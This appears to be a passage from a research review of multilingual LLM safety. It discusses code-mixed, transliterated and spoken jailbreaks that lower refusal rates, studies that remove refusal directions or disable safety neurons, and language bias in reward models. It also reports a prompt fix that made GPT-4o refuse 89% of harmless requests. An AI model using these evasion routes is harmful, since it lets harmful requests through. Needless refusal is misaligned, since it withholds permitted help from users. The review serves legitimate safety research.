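In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tested more plausible mixtures in spoken requests. They translated JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests and 100 matching harmless ones from English into German, Spanish, French and Italian. GPT-4o then mixed each pair of languages, replacing 40% to 60% of the words, and a speech synthesizer read the results aloud. This material is also machine-made, but native speakers checked the text and the recordings.

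GPT-4.1 sorted the responses of nine audio models into refusals, deflections (irrelevant or off-topic replies) and harmful compliance. The table gives average percentages for the harmful requests.

| Languages in the request | Refused | Deflected | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 81.5 | 2.0 | 16.4 |
| English and another | 79.3 | 3.7 | 17.0 |
| Two other than English | 69.8 | 9.3 | 20.9 |

Mixing English with another language made almost no difference to compliance on average, and three of the nine models complied slightly less often. Pairs without English raised compliance more, but part of that increase may come from the absence of English rather than from mixing. Models usually complied least in English, and the one-language average includes English. If every model had refused every request in English, the other four languages would have averaged 20.5%, almost as high as the mixed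 pairs. For GPT-4o, however, the same calculation gives at most 8.5%, while its actual rate on pairs without English was 16.8%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures are at most 3.4% and 7.9%. Mixing itself therefore probably made these two models comply more often.

The fall in refusals is better established than the rise in compliance. Two people checked 180 of GPT-4.1's labels and agreed with it least often, 77% of the time, on language pairs without English. When the two people disagreed with each other, it was nearly always over whether a response was a deflection or harmful compliance, and never over whether it was a refusal or harmful compliance.

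The models' responses to harmless requests show that they understood mixed speech less well. Average compliance with these requests fell from 70.9% in one language to 55.7% in pairs without English, and deflections rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. A model that doesn't understand a request can't give a relevant harmful answer, so poor comprehension alone should have lowered harmful compliance. Ceccatelli and colleagues conclude that the rise in harmful compliance reflects a failure of safety training. SALMoNN, which failed almost completely at transcribing speech, did show a fall in harmful compliance, from 24.8% to 10.7%, as poor comprehension would predict.

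As with the Grok results, it remains possible that a model understands enough of a request to help with it but misses the words that make it harmful. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025) reports something similar in text, where safety-critical words had less influence on a model's output once the prompt was code-mixed.

### How well do models understand mixed text?

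Tests with harmless questions can measure comprehension separately from refusal. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeMixQA, a set of hard factual questions that mix English with twelve other languages. Four of them, Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu, appear both in their usual script and in Latin letters, which makes 16 variants. GPT-5.2 wrote the mixed questions, and native speakers rated a sample.

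The paper reports an average relative drop in accuracy of about 11% across eleven models. The average score, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell 2.3 points, from 16.9 in English to about 14.6. GPT-4.1, the strongest model in the test, fell from 40.1 to 36.8. Neither script was consistently easier across the models.

Models did slightly better on mixed-language questions that kept English grammar than on those that kept the other language's grammar. But native speakers found the questions with English grammar less natural, rating them 3.0 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for the others. A benchmark that uses English grammar for its mixed questions may therefore slightly overstate how well models do with real users.

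*Lost in the Mix* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of mixing languages depends on which language is inserted into which. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mix languages in three standard tests of reading, knowledge and inference. Replacing English nouns with Arabic, German, French or Chinese ones lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 70% to 66% or 67%. Inserting English words into other languages often raised accuracy. In Arabic text, it raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 35% to 48%. Mixing can thus make a request easier to understand if the model is weak in the main language.

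Newer models still lose some accuracy when a request mixes languages. Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026) mixed English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil, all in Latin letters, in *Indi-RomCoM*. Software produced the text, and bilingual people checked samples. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 68.7% across seven tasks in English and 61.2% at the heaviest level of mixing. Recognizing toxic text was among the tasks with the lowest accuracy, which is a concern for anyone who uses a language model to filter mixed-language messages.

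These losses are small next to the changes in refusal that Minionese reports. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 85% of harmful Hindi requests in the usual script but only about 1% in Latin letters, whereas CodeMixQA found no consistent loss from using Latin letters. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different models and transliteration methods, but it suggests that poor comprehension does not fully explain the drop in refusals for Hindi. Poor comprehension could explain much more for Yoruba and Zulu, but none of these three comprehension tests includes either language.

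### Hindi and English as people type them

Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, sampled 3,153 real WhatsApp questions from pregnant women, mothers and carers, supplied by a maternal health charity in India. The questions were in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. Of the 860 Hindi messages, 702 were in Latin letters. Many messages also contain English words and informal spelling, as in "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", which asks what to do and avoid in the eighth month.

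The models had to label each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. GPT-4o labelled the message above as too vague, but correctly labelled similar questions in English and in Marathi script as non-emergencies. The table gives average percentages for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-80B across all languages other than English.

| Correct label | Model's label | Usual script | Latin letters |
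|---|---|---|---|
| Not an emergency | Not an emergency | 83.4 | 67.4 |
| Not an emergency | Too vague | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| Not an emergency | Emergency | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Emergency | Emergency | 66.8 | 65.4 |
| Emergency | Too vague | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Emergency | Not an emergency | 21.2 | 15.3 |

The main problem with messages in Latin letters was that models more often treated clear questions as vague. Models recognized emergencies almost equally well in both scripts, and mistook fewer emergencies for routine questions when the messages were in Latin letters. The authors estimate that the gap between scripts could cause nearly two million extra errors among the 41 million people the charity has reached. That estimate assumes about one message per person and counts a routine question labelled as vague the same as a missed emergency.

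People who type in Latin letters may also ask different questions. To control for this, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 453 medical prompts into both scripts. Scores were 5.4 points lower on average for Latin letters. When another model judged that the tested model had understood both versions, the score was still lower for Latin letters, at 70.9 compared with 74.8 for the usual script. A model can therefore understand a message and still make a worse decision because of its script. If the same happens with harmful requests, better comprehension alone would not restore refusals.

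The study doesn't separate the effect of script from the effect of mixing in English words, and it contains no harmful requests. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) collected harmful prompts from people, including many that mix English with local languages. Their 524 participants, mostly students in India, Nigeria and Ghana, submitted about 26,000 prompts and images. But the prompts were for image generators, and the collection can't show how often mixed prompts succeed because participants submitted only the failures they found.

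### Wrong languages and needless refusals

Bilingual users also get replies in a language they didn't want. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, examined 335 real conversations that mixed Korean and English and found that users specified the reply language in only 45. To test whether models can infer which language the user wants, they took questions from existing collections, many written by real users, and had GPT-4o insert nouns from the other language. Native speakers chose the language they would expect in reply, usually the one that supplied the sentence's grammar. For over 92% of the prompts, they said a reply in the wrong language would lead them to specify the language next time or ask for a new answer.

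The five models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, replied in the expected language 61% to 86% of the time. This fell to 58% to 68% on a harder set, where users gave an instruction in one language about a text in the other. All five did almost perfectly when the prompt named the language, so their errors came from misjudging which language to use.

The errors mostly favoured the language other than English. When an English question contained Chinese nouns, GPT-5.1 replied in English only 8.8% of the time. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, warned that models tend to revert to a dominant language such as English. Oh and colleagues found that the reply language followed superficial features of the prompt, such as the share of letters in each script and the language of the last word. A bilingual user can therefore change the reply language by moving a noun to the end of the question.

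Answers may also be less accurate. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) found that all three models tested made up facts substantially more often in Hindi or Hinglish than in English. The questions were machine-generated and covered the same facts in each language.

Subtracting SpeechJBB's compliance and deflection rates from 100% shows that the nine models refused about 24% of harmless requests in one language and about 28% in pairs without English. The increase is small, and the averages are high partly because SALMoNN refused 62% of harmless requests in one language and Audio Flamingo 3 refused 35%. Irrelevant replies hurt bilingual speakers more than the extra refusals did.

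The researchers tried to fix this with a prompt that told the models to restate unclear requests in English and check the user's intent before answering. GPT-4o's refusal rate for harmful requests rose by less than two percentage points, to 88%, but its refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 11% to 89%. Testing the prompt only on harmful requests would have missed the increase in refusals of harmless ones.

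None of these studies tested harmful mixed text on a leading model from 2026. The three models in the Minionese study date from 2024. Das and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash only for comprehension, and the OLA tests of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro measured only which language the models replied in. The newest evidence on refusals comes from Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model tested in SpeechJBB. It complied with 24% of harmful spoken requests in a single language, 30% of those that mixed English with another language, and 33% of those that mixed languages other than English.

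## Why can a refusal learned in one language fail in another?

Poor comprehension explains only part of the drop in refusals, so researchers have also looked for causes in models' internal computations. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Later layers use these activations as input.

To find out whether activations carry information about harm, researchers usually compare averages. They record the activations at one token and one layer for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, then subtract:

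**d = mean(harmful activations) − mean(harmless activations)**

This difference of means, d, is a direction in the space of activations. Projecting a new request's activations h onto it gives a score for how far along the direction they lie:

**score(h) = (h · d) / |d|**

The dot product h · d multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results, and |d| is the length of d.

In an invented model, each activation has only two numbers. In English, harmful requests average (6, 3) and harmless ones (2, 0), so d = (4, 3) and |d| = 5. The average harmful request scores (6 × 4 + 3 × 3) / 5 = 6.6, and the average harmless one scores 1.6. The model refuses whenever the score exceeds 4. The table adds three imaginary languages, all scored along the English direction.

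| Language | Harmful average | Harmless average | Difference | Harmful score | Harmless score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (6, 3) | (2, 0) | (4, 3) | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Shifted | (3, 1) | (−1, −2) | (4, 3) | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| Squeezed | (3, 1.5) | (2.2, 0.9) | (0.8, 0.6) | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Turned | (1, 4) | (4, 0) | (−3, 4) | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The model fails to refuse the average harmful request in all three languages, but for different reasons. In the shifted language, the two groups are as far apart as in English, but every score is 3.6 lower. In the squeezed language, the difference between the groups points the same way as in English but is only a fifth as long, so individual requests, which scatter around the averages, overlap more. In the turned language, the groups are far apart, but the difference is at right angles to the English direction, so scores along that direction don't separate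 them. Researchers measure such angles with cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The model fails in the shifted and squeezed languages even though both have a cosine similarity of 1 with English.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a direction in the activations of each of 13 open chat models that mediates refusal, now known as the refusal direction. Erasing it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it induced refusals of harmless ones. These are causal tests because they change one thing inside the model and measure the effect on its behaviour.

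### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Chat models refuse most harmful English requests and answer most harmless ones, so a difference of means could reflect harmfulness, refusal or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They examined activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. Requests grouped by whether they were harmful at the first position and by whether the model refused them at the second, where harmful requests that the model answered were grouped with the harmless ones.

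To test causation, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm. When the request was harmless, strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction left it at "No". The change to "Certainly" is more convincing evidence, because pushing a model towards refusal would not produce that answer. The unchanged "No" is ambiguous, since it is also a natural way to begin a refusal. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a training method, also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions.

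A model that answers a harmful request in Zulu may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have recognized the harm and failed to refuse. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, points out that refusal rates cannot distinguish these two failures, which need different fixes.

### One refusal direction for many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages. Removing the English refusal direction made models comply with far more harmful requests in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90%. The models evidently use much the same direction to refuse in all these languages.

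The paper's explanation for why models refuse less often in some languages is that, much as in the squeezed language, harmful and harmless requests are less well separated outside English. The paper measures this separation with the silhouette score, which compares each request's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score of 1 means clean separation and 0 means overlap.

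| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

English has the highest silhouette score in every model, but the scores for other languages fit the explanation poorly. Llama complied with 3.5% of harmful requests in German and 82.9% in Yoruba, although by this measure it separated harmful from harmless requests better in Yoruba. The paper attributes the higher score to the harmful Yoruba requests forming a compact group. If so, the silhouette score is a poor measure of what matters for refusal. Stronger evidence is that the harmful requests the models answered lay between the refused requests and the harmless ones, and that moving their activations towards those of refused requests restored nearly all the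 refusals. But the same pattern would appear if the language's activations were shifted.

Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little text. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the tests on Qwen2.5 14B and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik.

| Language | Harmful requests answered | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
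| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

In this model, poor separation does coincide with compliance. But Yoruba's separation is far below English's here, while it was the second best in the smaller Qwen model, so the measure depends heavily on the model and the layer.

Ivanova took the English refusal direction from layer 30. At that layer, only the Belarusian direction was roughly parallel to it, and the Bashkir direction was almost exactly at right angles. Comparing all layers revealed alignment that layer 30 alone would have missed. Bashkir aligned best with English around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik around layers 20 to 25.

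Adding the English direction still reduced compliance in these languages, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Removing the direction computed from Bashkir, however, barely changed compliance in English and lowered it from 88% to 72% in Bashkir, although removing a refusal direction should raise compliance. Ivanova concludes that neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction reliably affects refusal in any language. This is too strong for Tajik, since removing its direction raised compliance from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian.

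The Bashkir direction may be poor because there were too few suitable examples. Wang and colleagues' method keeps only harmful requests that the model shows some tendency to refuse. Since the model answers 88% of harmful Bashkir requests, few are left to average, and those may be unusual.

### Harm recognized but not acted on?

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, extended the same test set to 23 languages, including Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They computed one direction from ten high-resource languages and scored requests in the other languages along it. For each language they reported the AUC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, including some in which the models seldom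 refused.

Harmful requests in low-resource languages also had lower scores on average. The AUC doesn't reflect this because it only compares requests within one language. In the shifted language above, every harmful request could score higher than every harmless one and still fall below the threshold of 4. To test whether the direction causes refusals, the researchers strengthened it. This restored many refusals, and the lower-resource languages needed more strengthening.

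Aziz and colleagues conclude that the gap reflects a failure to act more than a failure to recognize harm. That depends on what counts as recognition. A researcher with Swahili examples to compare can tell that a score of 3.0 is high for Swahili. The model may not make that comparison, in which case the score just means that it registers the request as mildly harmful, which could reasonably be called weak recognition. The evidence shows that the information is present and that the scores are lower, but not whether the gap is mainly a failure to act or a result of weak recognition.

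The paper's conclusion, that a complete lack of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures, is also milder than its title. Some failures remained even after the researchers strengthened the direction on every request that their own classifier labelled harmful. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were harmful requests that the classifier had labelled harmless. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier had labelled correctly but the model still answered. Llama's were split about evenly between the two kinds. The three models therefore don't share a single fault. The classifier belongs to the researchers, though, so its mistakes don't show what Gemma itself failed to recognize.

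Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, make a similar argument about Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model built for English and Indian languages. In the middle of the network, the harm direction in English had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with those in Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The harm direction was nearly at right angles to the change in activations that accompanied a refusal, and that change was largest in the last layers. The harm direction can still cause refusals in this model. Strengthening it while the model wrote turned 65% of harmful answers into refusals, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same size, and led the model to refuse only 4% of harmless requests.

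Kompella and Mahajan found that harmful requests could be detected in all six languages they tested, but less reliably in the five other than English. The difference between harmful and harmless requests was 1.5 to 1.7 times as large in English, and classifiers detected harm about seven percentage points more accurately. Their claim that the language gap "is not a detection failure" is therefore more clear-cut than their measurements. Sarvam's developers built their model for these languages, so the result may not carry over to a model that has seen little Twi or Bashkir.

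### The case against a universal representation of harm

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions and then rewrote them to suit local usage. The main measure is the share of the English direction that a language's own difference of means retains:

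**retained = (d_English · d_language) / (d_English · d_English)**

In the invented example, the figure is 100% for the shifted language, 20% for the squeezed one and 0% for the turned one. At layer 16 of three models, it was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in several. The exception was Swahili in Llama 3.1 8B, at 27%. The paper interprets this as strong evidence against a representation of harm that all languages share.

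Aziz and colleagues tested Swahili and Amharic on two of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and found that a direction taken from other languages separated harmful from harmless requests well above chance. Differences in models or languages can't explain why the studies disagree. The choice of layer may be part of the reason in Llama, where the studies used layers 10 and 16, but it is unlikely to explain much in Qwen, where they used layers 15 and 16.

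A more likely cause is the choice of harmless text. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmless instructions into every language. Oppong and colleagues used a prompt-safety dataset for English, a collection of parallel sentences for Twi, and instruction datasets for the other three languages. Their difference of means therefore captures any difference in topic, style or format as well as harm, so the English and Twi directions could differ even in a model that represents harm identically in both languages.

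The harmless text also undermines a second finding. The directions for literal and localized questions were almost parallel within each language, with cosine similarities of 0.95 or more. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models encode the concepts but don't connect them to refusal. But both directions were computed by subtracting the same harmless average, so both include whatever distinguishes that text from harmful questions in general, and they could be nearly parallel even if the model didn't encode the meaning of either version.

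The paper's evidence on comprehension is contradictory. The main text cites a Swahili answer by Mistral as proof that the model understood a harmful request and complied, but the native speaker who commented on the same example wrote that the model failed to understand the literal version and had only limited understanding of the localized one. The link between a language's alignment with English and refusal is also weak. Averaged over models, the probability of a standard refusal phrase was 3.6% in Hausa, which had the weakest alignment with English, and only 0.2% in Swahili. As the paper acknowledges, its geometric evidence is correlational, and the way models break up Amharic words may distort it.

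### What a successful probe shows

The AUC results above come from a simple probe, a classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains the standard objection to such evidence, which is that the model may not use the information a probe finds. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

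Experiments have found such cases. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for parts of the image that contained objects, but replacing those activations didn't change the model's answer. Replacing the activations for the same parts in the middle layers did change the answer, even though probes found little information about the count there. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing the features that a probe shared with the model changed the model's output much more than removing features that only the probe relied on.

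A probe for harm can also succeed by detecting something else. Wang and Aziz's test set takes its harmful requests from collections of malicious instructions and its harmless ones from a collection of everyday tasks, so a probe that only detected words about crime would do well. The choice of control also matters. In the encoded-prompt study, a standard statistical test supported the probe on fourteen encodings, but a stricter comparison with text that the model could not decode supported it on only two. The researchers also withdrew their attempt to use a transferred probe to distinguish a model that no longer recognizes harm from one that recognizes it but doesn't use that recognition.

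The Minionese study uses a harder test, because each harmless request copies the structure and length of a harmful one. Ifebi and colleagues found that probes still detected harm well in most languages, but their performance fell towards chance in late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. Aziz and colleagues detected harm in Yoruba at well above chance, but at earlier layers and with easier comparisons. Some of what their method detects in Yoruba may therefore be topic rather than harm.

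Causal tests avoid the main weakness of probes, but they also have limits. If strengthening a direction makes the model refuse in Swahili, later layers must be able to respond to that direction. This does not prove that a weak signal caused the original failure, because strengthening the direction enough might produce a refusal whatever the cause.

### How much do the set-ups explain?

The table compares the studies on the points most likely to affect their results.

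| Study | Models | Harmless comparison | Layer for the main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Same everyday tasks, translated | Chosen by causal test |
| Aziz and colleagues | The same three | Same everyday tasks, translated | Chosen by causal test |
| Ivanova | Qwen2.5 14B | Same everyday tasks, translated | 30 |
| Oppong and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B | Different collections | 16 |
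| Kompella and Mahajan | Sarvam-30B | Matched harmless versions | 11 of 19 |
| Ifebi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Aya Expanse 8B | Matched harmless versions | All |

Some of the disagreement arises because studies examined different layers. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, split the activations of three models into many features and looked for those that predicted harmful or harmless answers. Across eight languages, these features were strongest in late layers, but the languages shared most of them in the middle layers. Kompella and Mahajan found something similar in Sarvam, which sends each token to a few of its many specialized subnetworks. The subnetworks most associated with harm overlapped substantially between English and the Indian languages in the middle of the network and hardly at all at the end. So a study of middle layers will tend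 to find a more universal representation than a study of late ones. This doesn't explain the results for Bashkir, which aligned best with English in later layers, or those in Minionese, where the angle between each language and English hardly changed with depth.

Models also differ. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that safety features and features marking the prompt's language pointed in similar directions in the late layers of Llama and Qwen but were mostly separate in Gemma. Minionese found that languages with a stronger harm signal had a weaker refusal signal in Aya and Llama but a stronger one in Qwen.

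The refusal rates that these studies try to explain also depend on the grader. Gemma 2 9B refused about 43% of the 572 harmful Yoruba requests in the shared test set according to the guard model that Wang and colleagues used, and 67% according to the AI judge that Aziz and colleagues used. Aziz and colleagues report that their judge tends to overcount refusals.

Studies of individual neurons suggest that languages share part of the machinery for refusing. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified neurons that mattered for safety in both English and another language, fewer than 0.3% of the total. Disabling them in Qwen3 8B raised the attack success rate outside English from 18% to 28%, while disabling random neurons left it at 18%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 34% to 41%. Disabling all the safety neurons found for each language had a much larger effect,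 raising the average over all languages, including English, from 16% to 41% in Qwen3 and from 30% to 67% in Llama. Zhang, Xie and colleagues say that other languages rely strictly on the neurons they share with English, but these figures suggest that the remaining neurons matter too. *Safety Kernel* (2026) also tested neurons by suppressing them and reports a small set of safety neurons shared across languages.

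Overall, the evidence favours the view that many languages share a refusal mechanism, but that the harm signal reaching it is weaker in some of them. It is less certain whether a model recognizes harm at all in the languages with the least training text, and the answer may differ between Swahili and Bashkir.

### Transliteration and mixing

Ifebi and colleagues propose that different alterations to a prompt make refusals fail in different ways. In their account, translation into languages such as Hindi and Swahili leaves the harm signal intact but too weak along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. The signal itself breaks down in the languages with the least text, and also when Hindi or Korean is written in Latin letters. Code-mixing disrupts how the model identifies the language it is processing.

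Only the explanations for translation rest on measurements of activations, because the probes, separation scores and angles all come from fully translated requests. The researchers inferred the other two explanations from patterns in the refusal rates, such as the steadier success of code-mixing across languages. Even for translation, most of the failures they classified were mixed, with both the harm signal and the refusal signal weak, so failing to recognize harm and failing to act on it are less distinct than their account implies.

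A rival explanation for code-mixing failures is that the model partly misses the harm, whether or not it identifies the languages correctly, because harmful words have less influence on its output when the prompt is mixed. This explanation also has exceptions. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* describes a question built on a prejudiced stereotype that drew a harmful answer in both English and Hinglish. The key words were equally influential in both versions, and the model's safety training had already failed in English.

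## Do reward models, AI judges and answer checkers treat languages alike?

Developers use reward models, AI judges and answer checkers to train models, filter their outputs and compare them. Each of these uses can go wrong if an answer's score depends on its language as well as its content.

An evaluator can rank answers correctly in every language and still give one language higher scores than another. Suppose that its score for answer x in language l is the answer's quality, f(x), plus a bonus for the language, b(l):

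**score(x, l) = f(x) + b(l)**

When the evaluator compares a good answer c with a bad answer r in the same language, the bonus cancels out:

**score(c, l) − score(r, l) = f(c) − f(r)**

Suppose the bad answer has a quality of 2, the good one has a quality of 6, and a filter passes every score above 3. In English, which gets no bonus, only the good answer passes. In a language with a bonus of 2, the scores become 4 and 8, so the ranking is still correct but both answers pass.

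Training a reward model doesn't necessarily remove such a bonus. Developers often train reward models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a method that uses only the difference between the two scores. If both answers in every pair are in the same language, the training data contain no information about how a score in Hindi should compare with one in English.

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) created *M-RewardBench*, a multilingual test of how well evaluators rank answers, which later studies have reused. Most of it comes from RewardBench, an English benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and an evaluator's accuracy is the share of items where it prefers the better answer. The researchers translated the items into more than 20 languages with Google Translate, then had people check the translations and filtered out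 bad ones.

Accuracy was lower in other languages than in English, by about 3% on average for AI judges and by more than 8% for the other types of reward model. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy varied little, from 82% in Persian to 85% in French. The accuracy of URM, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, ranged from 64% in Hebrew to 80% in Spanish. These figures measure only ranking, so GPT-4 Turbo's steady results don't show that it scores languages on the same scale.

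### Higher scores in lower-resource languages

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) used the same items to compare the scores themselves. Four AI judges, which graded answers from 1 to 5, and four reward models each scored the same content in English and 22 other languages. The table gives average scores for nine of the languages. The reward models' scores are standardized because each model has its own range.

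| Language | AI judges (1 to 5) | Reward models (standardized) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Ukrainian | 3.37 | 0.21 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

Among the reward models, languages with a smaller share of web pages tended to get higher scores, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Indonesian was an exception. The pattern was weaker among the judges. These languages are lower-resource only relative to the others tested, since the paper classes all 23 as high- or medium-resource. The test did not include Zulu, Yoruba or Swahili, where refusals often failed.

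The safety items include the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The better answer challenges the premise, and the worse one accepts it. A reward model from the developer Skywork, based on Llama 3.1 8B, ranked the two correctly in both English and Ukrainian, but it scored the worse answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. A filter with a threshold of 0 would block the worse answer in English and pass it in Ukrainian.

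Zhou, Resck and colleagues report that their threshold separated the two versions, but this doesn't fit their other figures. The same reward model's median safety scores were −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi, so the median over all languages is probably well below −4.51. A threshold set at that median would pass both versions. The example shows how far a score can shift, but it doesn't establish how the study's filter would have treated this answer.

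The overall acceptance rates are better evidence. The researchers set one threshold for all languages so that half of the scores would pass. Skywork's Llama-based model passed 23% of the English safety answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, although it ranked pairs correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. The study's headline gap between the most and least accepted languages is 43 points, for difficult chat questions. That figure seems to be an average over the four reward models, because this model alone has a 44-point gap between English and Ukrainian.

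The paper's abstract also describes ranking accuracy as above 90%, but only one of the eight evaluators averaged that across chat and safety. Ties also counted as correct, which helps judges that can give only five different grades. The paper's basic point still holds, because large gaps in acceptance also appeared where accuracy was above 95%.

It matters more that the researchers scored only the worse answer from each pair. They did this because the better answers tended to bunch together near the top of the scale. Every answer that passed the filter was therefore the one people had judged worse. In the safety category, the worse answer is usually harmful, but it can also be a needless refusal of a harmless request.

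If a test scores only worse answers, a higher score in one language has two possible explanations. The evaluator may score every answer in that language higher, or it may be less able to tell good answers from bad ones in that language and give both middling scores. The invented scores below show the difference.

| | English | Language with a bonus | Language with blurred judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
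| Good answer | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Bad answer | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The bad answer rises from 2 to 4 in both cases, so the study's main results can't distinguish them. Two of its other results suggest that blurred judgement plays a part. Reward scores varied most in English, with a standard deviation of 5.92, compared with 4.69 in Persian. All four reward models also ranked chat and safety answers at least as accurately in English as in any other language. Scoring the better answers as well would help settle the question.

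Translation may also affect scores. Zhou, Resck and colleagues say the items were professionally translated by people, whereas Gureja and colleagues say they used Google Translate and checked the output. Machine translation can make a clumsy answer read better or soften a harmful one, which would raise its score even if the evaluator had no language bias.

Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, also scored lower-resource languages more generously, with acceptance gaps of 14 to 33 points. *CroCo* (2026) reports similar average scores across languages from a newer Skywork reward model based on Qwen3 8B, which may be a counterexample. But the scored answers had been written separately in each language by two models. If the answers were worse in some languages, equal averages would be a sign of leniency towards those languages.

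### Separate thresholds and mixed text

One remedy is to subtract each language's average bonus from its scores, which has the same effect as giving each language its own threshold. Zhou, Resck and colleagues tried this with the four reward models. The table gives the gap in acceptance, in percentage points, between the most and least accepted languages.

| Category | One threshold | After correction |
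|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Difficult chat | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |

The researchers also report that the correction removed all variation in average scores between languages. This result was guaranteed, because subtracting each language's deviation from the overall average makes the averages equal. The smaller acceptance gaps are a real improvement, but the researchers seem to have calculated the averages from the same answers they used for the test, so the correction may work less well on new text.

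A gap remains after the correction for two reasons. Scores are more spread out in some languages than in others, so equal averages don't guarantee equal acceptance rates. The reward models also score some answers unusually high or low in particular languages. This accounts for about 19% of the remaining variation, and no single adjustment per language can remove it.

Separate thresholds also require software that identifies the language of each text, and code-mixing can cause errors in that step. Zhou, Resck and colleagues tested this with Skywork's Llama-based reward model by placing Hindi safety content inside English text. To pass half of the answers in each language, the threshold had to be −22.06 for English and −13.45 for Hindi. A mixed text with a score of −18 would therefore pass if the software labelled it English but fail if it labelled it Hindi.

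A widely available language identifier labelled 44% of the mixed items as English. With the English threshold, 75% of these passed instead of the intended 50%. The rise applies only to the mislabelled items, so the effect on the whole mixed set would be smaller. The test used only one reward model and one artificial way of mixing, and it didn't cover Hindi in Latin letters, which a language identifier could also mistake for English.

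### What uncertainty explains

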